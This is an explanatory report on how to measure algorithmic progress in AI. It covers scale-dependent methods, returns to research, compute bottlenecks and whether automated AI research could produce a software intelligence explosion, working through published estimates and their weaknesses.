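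Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is in ordinary use. But all these estimates also miss some of the progress in post-training, which makes progress look slower. Post-training is the stage when developers teach a model that has already learned from large amounts of text to follow instructions and to reason. Epoch AI finds that published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

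With this much uncertainty, a single percentage for compute's share of the gains is likely to mislead. A useful estimate specifies the slope, the source of the compute figures, and whether it applies to frontier or catch-up progress. It also gives the split between compute and methods for at least a high and a low slope.

### Faster progress and smaller training runs

A constant yearly rate may also be the wrong model. When Ho and colleagues (2025) allowed the trend in frontier capability to change slope once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 a year before it and 0.689 after. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just under the twofold threshold they had set for detecting one. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

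Other evidence supports the finding. METR's researchers had noticed a similar change in 2024, when the doubling time of the time horizon may have fallen from seven months to four. Epoch AI's article on faster progress, the source of the ECI scores quoted earlier, found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. These measures share many models and some benchmarks, so they are not independent confirmations.

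More training compute does not seem to explain any speedup in capability gains. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI, although the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. If capability sped up while training compute did not, the difference counts as better methods in the equations. In the time-horizon equation, a doubling time of four months and compute growth of 4.4-fold a year imply that algorithmic efficiency grows 22-fold a year. Slower compute growth would make that figure higher.

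GPT-5 is the clearest case of better methods replacing training compute. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts aren't public. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the initial learning from text, as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model trained for $22 million in total could match one that used $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

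OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, post-training data and compute for experiments, and that competition pushed it to release something sooner. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with its next flagship model.

GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the Rosetta Stone capability scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With k at 0.168, training compute would have had to grow 28-fold to produce that difference on its own. Since training compute probably fell, a simple split attributes more than the whole gain to better methods and a negative share to compute. However, part of the gain came from letting GPT-5 use more compute when it answers, which none of these equations include.

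The case doesn't show that larger training runs had stopped improving models. tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as the trend predicted from its extra compute. Post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models.

The answer also depends on whether the analyst counts only the compute of GPT-5's final training run or also that of the many trial runs it took to find the new techniques. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute overall to develop than GPT-4.5.

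## When the value of a method depends on training scale

All these splits treat a better method as a fixed multiplier on compute, so a technique that halves the compute needed for a small model should also halve it for a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes one method that roughly behaves like this and one that doesn't. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016, and developers still use it. But multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, helps a small model very little and a large one a great deal.

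Multi-query attention is a scale-dependent method, meaning its efficiency advantage changes with training compute. Part of the gain from using it with more compute therefore requires both, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

### The missing term

The log-additive regression can accommodate such a method with one more term:

capability = β₀ + β·x + δ·D + θ·D·x

Here x is the number of factors of ten by which training compute exceeds some reference amount, and D is 1 for models that use the new method and 0 for the others. The new method's advantage at the reference amount is δ. The interaction term θ is how much that advantage grows with each tenfold increase in compute. To match a model trained with the new method, the old one would need M times as much compute, where

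M = 10^((δ + θ·x)/β)

Suppose that β is 1, δ is 0.5, θ is 0.25 and the reference amount is 10^22 FLOP. The new method is then worth a factor of 3.2 at 10^22 FLOP and 10 at 10^24, but it has no benefit at 10^20.

A developer that moves from the old method at 10^22 FLOP to the new one at 10^24 gains 3 points: 2 from compute alone, 0.5 from the method alone and 0.5 from the interaction. The method's share is 1 point (33%) if the analyst counts compute first, but 0.5 points (17%) if the analyst counts the method first. Shapley values would give it 25%, but they split the interaction evenly by convention and don't show what the developer would have gained from the new method with compute held at 10^22.

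A regression without the interaction term averages over the scales in the sample. If a sample has equal numbers of old models centred on 10^22 FLOP and new ones centred on 10^24, with the same spread of compute in each group, the fitted slope is β + θ/2, or 1.125. The fitted method effect is the method's advantage halfway between the two centres, 0.75. The regression therefore gives a multiplier of 10^(0.75/1.125), or 4.6, at every scale. This is higher than the true value at 10^22 FLOP and less than half the true value at 10^24.

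Adding the term is easy, but estimating it requires small and large models trained with each method, and hardly anyone trains a large model without a method once it becomes standard. The evidence from released models is mixed. In the MMLU-Pro regressions, shared progress was much greater for the major developers' larger models than for their smaller ones, as we would expect if progress depended on scale, but the estimate for the smaller ones wasn't statistically significant. Scale-dependent improvements should also make the slope steeper for later models, but Llama 3.1 has a lower slope than Llama 2.

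### Retraining the old methods

An experimenter can avoid this problem by training models with old and new methods at several sizes. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Their model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The transformer, introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on earlier ones and is the design behind nearly all current language models. Most components mattered little. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its inputs, reduced the compute needed by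 a factor of 1.17. For a newer way of encoding word order, the factor was 1.44. Moving the normalization step earlier in each layer reduced compute by a factor of 1.87, and simplifying that step reduced it by only 1.09. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than a 5% difference.

The combined gain also differs from the product of the individual gains. Multiplying the individual estimates gives a predicted 3.55-fold efficiency advantage for a modern transformer over a "retro" one with four components reverted, but the measured figure was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it may perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. However, the 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many training runs. Individual training curves give 2.7, which is much closer to the prediction.

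The second set of experiments tested whether the gains change with scale. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text in order and keep a running summary of it. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers of several widths on the same web text, and tuned each type with equal effort. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, from every result and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

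If the remaining loss falls with compute to the power −α, and the exponents of the two methods differ, the new method's multiplier grows as

C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

where C is the compute used with the old method. With exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, for example, the multiplier would grow tenfold for every thousandfold increase in compute. Equal exponents would give a constant multiplier.

The modern and retro transformers had nearly equal exponents, but the LSTM's was clearly lower than the modern transformer's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. An ablation at one small size would have produced only one of these figures and would not have shown that the gap was growing.

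Another scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing data more slowly than model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The two recipes are similar at some scales but diverge in large training runs, so switching to Chinchilla scaling becomes more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain mathematically, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's recipe, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

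### Adding up eleven years

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. They published their first totals in November 2025 and later revised them downwards.

| Change | First version | Revised version | Share of revised gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 725-fold | 352-fold | 72% |
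| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes whose value doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 6,930-fold | 3,360-fold | 100% |

In the first version, the two scale-dependent changes together account for a factor of 2,700 in the total gain of 6,930-fold, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 for everything else. Their share of the gain is therefore 89% on a logarithmic scale, and 88% in the revised version. Dividing 2,700 by 6,930 would give 39%, which understates their share because the factors multiply.

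The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data and better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, could account for most of the gap. Estimates in the literature are gains of up to threefold from data and 1.68-fold from tokenizers, about fivefold together, but Gundlach and colleagues considered both figures too uncertain to include.

The totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens). The extrapolation goes to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 60,000 times as much. The fitted lines use data from 10^16 FLOP upwards, so the data cover little more than one factor of ten, and the extrapolation adds nearly five more. Over that distance, an error of 0.05 in the multiplier's exponent would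 change the result 1.7-fold, and an error of 0.2 would change it ninefold. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

The LSTM results are the less certain side of the comparison, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slopes. Earlier estimates give their result some support at intermediate scale. Their lines give the transformer a 77-fold advantage at 2017 levels of compute, compared with earlier estimates for the same transition of 60-fold and, at about 10^19 FLOP, 20- to 50-fold. Their estimate of the scale-dependent share could also be too low, because they treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain but note that the gain from newer ways of scaling these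 designs might depend on scale too.

### Compute growth behind the time trend

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in compute may explain most of this progress, because the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and a scale-dependent method becomes more valuable whenever compute grows, even if nobody invents anything. A regression of efficiency on time would attribute all of the progress to time.

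One illustration is a series of transformers that all use the same methods, including a mixture of experts, but are trained with more compute each year. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year in the first version's calculation. Measured against ordinary transformers, it stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero. A figure for yearly algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without the older method used for comparison and the training scale.

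The size of the gain also depends on the scale at which a developer works. At 10^18 FLOP, the first version finds only about a 20-fold gain over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain expected from ten years of Moore's law. Yet small models have improved very quickly since 2023, according to the catch-up estimates. Much of that improvement probably came from data and larger teacher models, which the experiments didn't cover. Epoch AI thinks that much of the measured efficiency gain may have come from better data and from scaling up a few scale-dependent changes.

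In a "software-only intelligence explosion", AI systems take over AI research and find better methods, which produce still better AI researchers, while the stock of chips barely grows. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* concludes that such an explosion looks unlikely, or at least quite slow. If past methods helped mainly because compute kept growing, researchers with a fixed amount of compute should expect less from their next discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious and describes scale-dependence as part of a plausible argument either for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

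The 88% includes the whole advantage of each method labelled "scale-dependent", including its value when it first appeared, so it is not the share of progress that would have disappeared without compute growth. The transformer, for example, already had an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute, and later compute growth raised this to 352-fold in 2023, a further factor of 4.6. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the transformer's 2023 advantage would have been available with compute frozen at its 2017 level.

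### Two ways to measure one year's progress

Tom Davidson, who writes for Forethought, agrees that scale-dependent methods weaken the case for a software intelligence explosion, but argues that the size of the effect depends on how companies measure efficiency and is probably small (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

He explains this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new one with better methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the scaling law for the company's 2025 methods, matching the new model with those methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP. The efficiency gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or 3.3-fold.

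Alternatively, the company could train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 budget. In the example, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, so the gain is 2.5-fold. The table gives the compute that the 2025 methods would need to match the performance in each case.

| | Trained with 10^25 FLOP | Trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 methods | 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
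| 2026 methods | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

From the top left to the bottom right, performance improves as much as it would have with the old methods and ten times the compute. That factor of 10 is the product of 3 from compute, 2.5 from methods and 1.33 from the interaction between them. The interaction is 12% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 3.3-fold figure for methods includes the whole interaction.

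Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 3.3-fold gain is how much compute the company saved on the model it built, so it applies when estimating that model's cost or effective compute. The 2.5-fold gain is what the new methods would have achieved without any more training compute. Someone forecasting progress on a fixed stock of chips needs this lower figure.

The choice affects estimates of r, the returns to research. In logarithms, a 2.5-fold gain is 24% smaller than a 3.3-fold gain. An r of 1.2 would therefore fall to 0.91, below the threshold of 1 that Davidson uses for an explosion. Even a year of compute growth can matter if the estimate is close to that threshold.

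### Why the interval matters

Davidson thinks that companies measure their progress every few months, so little compute growth can enter any one comparison. Suppose that, in the example above, new methods arrive and compute grows at a steady rate. Each quarterly measurement then combines a quarter of the year's compute growth with a quarter of its new methods, so the interaction, in logarithms, is about a sixteenth as large as in a single yearly comparison. Over four quarters, this adds up to a quarter of the yearly interaction, and the overstatement falls from 33% a year to about 7%.

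Longer intervals make the interaction larger. If the same company compared its methods only once every three years, the interaction would be nine times as large in logarithms. That is a 13-fold gain, which multiplies the 16-fold gain from methods at the original compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared methods across eleven years, so their large scale-dependent share is compatible with Davidson's small correction.

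His conclusion depends on a guess about company practice. He has heard rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year and supposes that companies calculate them the way that gave 3.3-fold in the example. Measuring more often helps only if the company compares each set of methods with the previous set and multiplies the gains. If it tests its latest methods every month but always against those of 2020, the figure includes all the compute growth since then.

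Davidson wants AI companies to publish data that would settle this question. To reproduce both of his calculations, an outsider would need the scaling law for the old methods, the performance of the new methods at both the old and new compute budgets, and the compute and date of every run. Results at several sizes would show whether the new methods' advantage grows steadily or levels off. Companies should also report how far they extrapolated. In the example, the 3.3-fold figure requires extending the 2025 scaling law to ten times the compute of the largest 2025 training run, while the 2.5-fold figure requires extending it to only 2.5 times that run's compute.

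The lower figure is expensive to obtain because it requires a second training run as large as the one for last year's best model. A company could run both sets of methods at much smaller sizes, but it would then have to extrapolate the results to larger ones, with the same risks as in the LSTM experiments.

### What compute growth can and can't explain

Recent progress gives some support to Davidson's side, because the training compute of most leading models grew less than threefold in the years after GPT-4. If gains depended on scale as strongly as in Davidson's example, a threefold increase would inflate the measured gain by only a third, far too little to explain the efficiency gains estimated for those years.

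METR has also examined Anthropic's internal data. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in the company's progress in late 2025, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this, because the data are private and the measure of capability is Anthropic's own. The finding also covers only the acceleration, so steady compute growth could still have inflated the measured gain by the same amount every year, before and after progress sped up.

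Frequent measurement does not account for the possibility that growing compute helps researchers find new methods as well as making old ones more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent method can look unimpressive in small experiments, and that some methods might do harm at small scale and help only in large runs. A company whose budget had stayed at 10^22 FLOP might never have adopted them. A comparison at last year's budget corrects for one year of compute growth, but the researchers who found this year's methods also benefited from all the growth in earlier years.

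Scale dependence matters to a forecast that starts from today's budgets only if methods that work at the present scale begin to run out. Companies could look for early signs of this in their own records by noting the smallest scale at which each adopted method first beat its predecessor. If that scale kept rising with the training budget, a freeze in compute would probably slow discovery by more than the 2.5-fold figure implies.

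## Treating research effort and experiment compute as experience

Predicting how much a freeze in compute would slow discovery requires a formula for how research produces efficiency gains. Most studies take it from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. The formula has the same form as Wright's law, with research effort in place of experience and the compute needed for a given performance in place of cost.

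### The Jones model as a learning curve

In the Jones model, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

R is research input per year, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they partly duplicate each other's work. A positive β means ideas get harder to find, so each 1% gain takes more research than the last.

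Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, adds up these improvements over time in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). The result is

A^β = A₀^β + β·θ·S

where A₀ is efficiency at the start and S is the total of R^λ over the years since. If λ is 1, S is simply cumulative research input. The A₀ term represents earlier experience, like the 134 planes that Boeing built before the production model of the B-17. Once S is large compared with that initial stock, A is proportional to S^(1/β). The compute needed for a fixed performance, 1/A, is then proportional to S^(−1/β), which is Wright's law.

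When λ is below 1, the same total research effort achieves more if a smaller team does it over a longer period. A team of 100 working for one year and a team of 25 working for four years both supply 100 researcher-years. With a λ of 0.5, however, the larger team adds 10 to S and the smaller one adds 20.

When research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative input, so r, the returns to research, equals λ/β. The corresponding learning rate is 1 − 2^(−r). An r of 1 means a learning rate of 50%, since doubling cumulative research halves the compute needed. Wright's 20% learning rate for aircraft labour corresponds to an r of 0.32.

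Steady growth also makes r easy to estimate. Efficiency can keep growing at a constant rate g_A only if β·g_A equals λ·g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research input. Therefore

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

An analyst needs just two growth rates. But this is also the ratio in Sahal's formula, which two unrelated trends can produce.

### Why r = 1 is the threshold

As long as people do the research and companies keep hiring, efficiency can grow steadily at any positive r. The threshold matters once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) analyse this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In the simplest version, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run.

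Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much research as the one before, but by then the workforce is 2^r times as large. With λ at 1, the time needed changes by a factor of

2/2^r = 2^(1−r)

If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last, so in the model infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 times the duration of the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so progress continues but keeps slowing. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and efficiency grows exponentially without any more chips or people.

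Ho and Whitfill (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025) point out that Jones wrote his model for whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The model also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Eth and Davidson themselves count the months needed to train each new AI model as an obstacle. An r above 1 is therefore better evidence that progress would speed up at first than it is of how far progress would go.

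Researchers have usually estimated r from the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Tadepalli uses both measures of efficiency, weighted equally.

### What counts as research input

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, or by 0.92 in natural log units. He gives half the weight to an estimate of 1.17, which he gets from the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half is split equally among three estimates for training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image classifiers, and 0.09 for language-model innovations whose value doesn't depend on scale. Without the 0.09 estimate, the weighted average would be 1.08.

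Staff at frontier AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a natural-log growth rate of 0.86. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold. In simulations that vary the inputs, the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

But researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill combine the two inputs in one index. Using data from OpenAI, they put growth at 1.3 a year for compute and 0.85 for staff. They weight compute by two thirds, its approximate share of research spending. This assumes that companies divide their money efficiently, in which case an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. The index grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. With Tadepalli's efficiency estimate, r becomes 0.92/1.15, or 0.80.

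The table shows what the same efficiency growth of 0.92 implies for different definitions of experience.

| Research input | Growth per year (logarithms) | r | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 | 95% |
| All staff at frontier companies | 0.86 | 1.07 | 52% |
| Staff and compute combined | 1.15 | 0.80 | 43% |
| Compute alone | 1.3 | 0.71 | 39% |

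The range from 0.71 to 4.4 comes entirely from differences in the denominator. The sector-wide figure would make sense if companies learned equally from everyone's research, which is unlikely, though they certainly learn something from outsiders. The compute figure is flawed because it measures OpenAI's spending in dollars rather than computation. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the amount of computation grows by about 1.56, the combined index grows by 1.33, and r falls to 0.69.

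Including compute also changes the threshold for self-sustaining progress. If research effort is proportional to K^(2/3)·L^(1/3), where K is experiment compute and L is labour, then doubling AI labour on fixed chips raises research effort by only 26%, and the condition becomes r/3 > 1. An r of 0.80 then gives 0.27, much further below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill's own efficiency estimate of 1.1 gives an r of 0.96, or 0.32 after dividing by three.

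The compute share affects this condition much more than it affects r. Ho and Whitfill guess that the share is between 0.59 and 0.75. As the share rises across that range, r falls only from 0.82 to 0.77, because staff and compute grow at fairly similar rates, but the figure compared with 1 in this condition falls from 0.34 to 0.19.

Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiment compute out of his model and calls this a serious limitation. His figure of 1.07 therefore applies if a shortage of experiments doesn't hold AI researchers back.

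### Earlier estimates

Published estimates of r from other kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found an r of 0.825 for the chess engine Stockfish, where they had the best data. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate progress with experiment compute held constant and AI labour proportional to the level of software. Tadepalli sets these studies beside his own:

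| Source | Domain | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mostly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

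Ho and Whitfill's two figures in the table use the number of published papers as research input. Paper counts reflect some differences in researchers' productivity, but they miss people who train models without publishing. They also assign each idea to one field. For example, researchers developed residual connections, which help signals pass through a deep network, for computer vision. These connections later became common in language models, but a count of language papers leaves out the vision research that produced them.

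*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites these central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 as evidence that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an explosion. It treats compute as a separate question and finds the evidence on it mixed. But the two questions are hard to separate. If compute has a weight of two thirds, research effort has only the remaining third, which reduces even the estimate of 1.89 to 0.63.

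Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho report 90% intervals for four other domains. Three include 1: 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for the amount of practice reinforcement learning needs, and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints. The interval for SAT solvers, programs that solve logic puzzles, is entirely above 1, at 1.28 to 6.90.

In their chess study, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that dividing the two growth rates, which is how Tadepalli gets 1.07, probably overestimates the returns by a lot. The r for language models could easily be below 1 if the same bias applied to them, but nobody has shown that it does.

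### Whether researchers can replace compute

Staff and compute have grown together, so growth rates alone can't show how much each contributes. Suppose efficiency growth of 0.92 equals r_L × 0.85 + r_K × 1.3, where r_L is the return to labour and r_K the return to compute. The equation fits if r_L = 1.08 and r_K = 0, but also if r_L = 0 and r_K = 0.71. If the number of chips were fixed, progress would be self-sustaining under the first pair of values, while extra AI researchers would achieve nothing under the second.

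Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use prices to try to get around this. They estimate the elasticity of substitution σ, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so better planning can make up for fewer experiments, and r = 1 remains the right threshold in the long run. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold applies to r multiplied by labour's weight, as in the calculation with one third.

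If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and compute limits how far even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort. Progress would then speed up only if ideas got easier to find as efficiency rose. If they did, even a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The baseline regression estimates how the ratio of research compute to staff varies with the ratio of wages to compute prices, with a separate intercept for each company. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour can easily replace compute.

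The other regression replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, on the assumption that companies need bigger experiments as their models grow. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

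The answers conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. For example, if compute gets 30% cheaper in a year and the largest training run grows fourfold, an experiment the size of the largest run costs 2.8 times as much as it did a year earlier. In both regressions, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. This looks like substitution in the baseline, where compute had become cheaper, but in the alternative, where large experiments had become more expensive, it suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

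The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year. If the true fraction was constant, using the wrong value would not affect the results, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The assumption is a particular problem for the alternative regression, because a fixed fraction means the number of large experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

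The baseline isn't secure either. With data only from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, σ is 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike the baseline, is below 1, the threshold under which compute becomes a bottleneck.

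### Efficiency and capability

The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a good one. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli avoids this assumption by dividing research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one can't fully make up for neglecting another.

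If efficiency rises but capability doesn't, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Let a be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let σ now be the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed (1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers would produce on their own. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is 5.9 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90%.

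If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, the same chips must cover more tasks without supplying more labour in total. A company with 1,000 researchers and chips that can do the work of another 1,000 can never produce more than 2,000 researchers would, even if AI can do every task. Self-sustaining progress therefore requires improvements in both capability and efficiency.

The capability condition has its own return, which is the number of times the limit on research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research:

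r_C = k·s·g_h/((1−σ)·g_R)

Tadepalli sets g_h, the growth of METR's time horizon, at 1.93 a year, or a doubling every 131 days. He attributes a share s of 0.46 to better algorithms, following the time-horizon study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. He sets the exponent k, which describes how quickly the amount of work falls off as tasks get longer, at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work that only people could do before. With staff growth of 0.86, r_C is 3.45, far above 1.

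This margin depends on two uncertain estimates. The estimate of k comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and starting the fit at one hour lowers k to 0.52. No direct estimate of σ exists, so Tadepalli takes his from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy. If both were at the low end of his ranges (k = 0.52 and σ = 0), r_C would be 0.54 and capability would grow too slowly.

In Tadepalli's simulations, the capability condition holds 85% of the time, the efficiency condition 56%, and both together 49%. He cautions against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it largely reflects wide uncertainty around an efficiency estimate close to 1. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

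### A threshold in ECI points

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that a company could test before AI has taken over all its research. Progress sustains itself if

r × (growth in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1 because efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year. For the last term, they use the relation between a model's ECI score and its training compute. Each unit increase in the natural log of compute adds about 6.5 points, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in compute, which would not hold for methods whose benefit depends on scale. Research effort then has to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each additional ECI point.

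Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or 9% per point. A figure of 15% would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

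The 9% is probably too high as an average. It depends on the engineers' own judgement, and the survey comes from the documentation of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If experiments also matter, research effort rises by less than staff speed does. With a weight of one third on labour, a fourfold speed-up raises research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

However, the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would average 17% a point over those eight, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining progress in the near future.

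The threshold depends on r, since the required gain is 1/(6.5·r). It rises to 19% per point with the r of 0.80 from staff and compute combined, and falls to 8% with Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models. The rough estimate of 9% would already exceed the 8% threshold.

### Problems with dividing growth rates

Tadepalli acknowledges that his growth rates cover different periods. The staff data mostly cover late 2022 onwards, the running-cost data cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the training estimates go back to 2012. If research staff grew by only 0.5 a year from 2012 to 2023, for example, language models' efficiency growth of 0.99 over those years would imply an r of 2 instead of 1.15.

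A recent hiring boom causes a further error even when the dates match. The formula uses the growth of cumulative research, but analysts measure the growth of current staff, and the two are equal only after a long period of steady growth. If staff grew by 0.2 a year for decades and then by 0.86 a year for three years, cumulative research would grow by an average of only 0.45 a year during the boom. With efficiency growth of 0.92 a year and λ at 1, the true r would be about 2, but dividing efficiency growth by staff growth would give 1.07.

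Headcount is also an imprecise measure of research effort. Whitfill and Wu's data don't distinguish researchers from operations and product staff, which biases the estimate unless the proportions stay the same. A company that has just started selling a popular product will probably hire many people who do no research. If the number of researchers grew by 0.64 a year while total staff grew by 0.86, r would be 1.44. Changes in the quality of new researchers could also bias the estimate in either direction.

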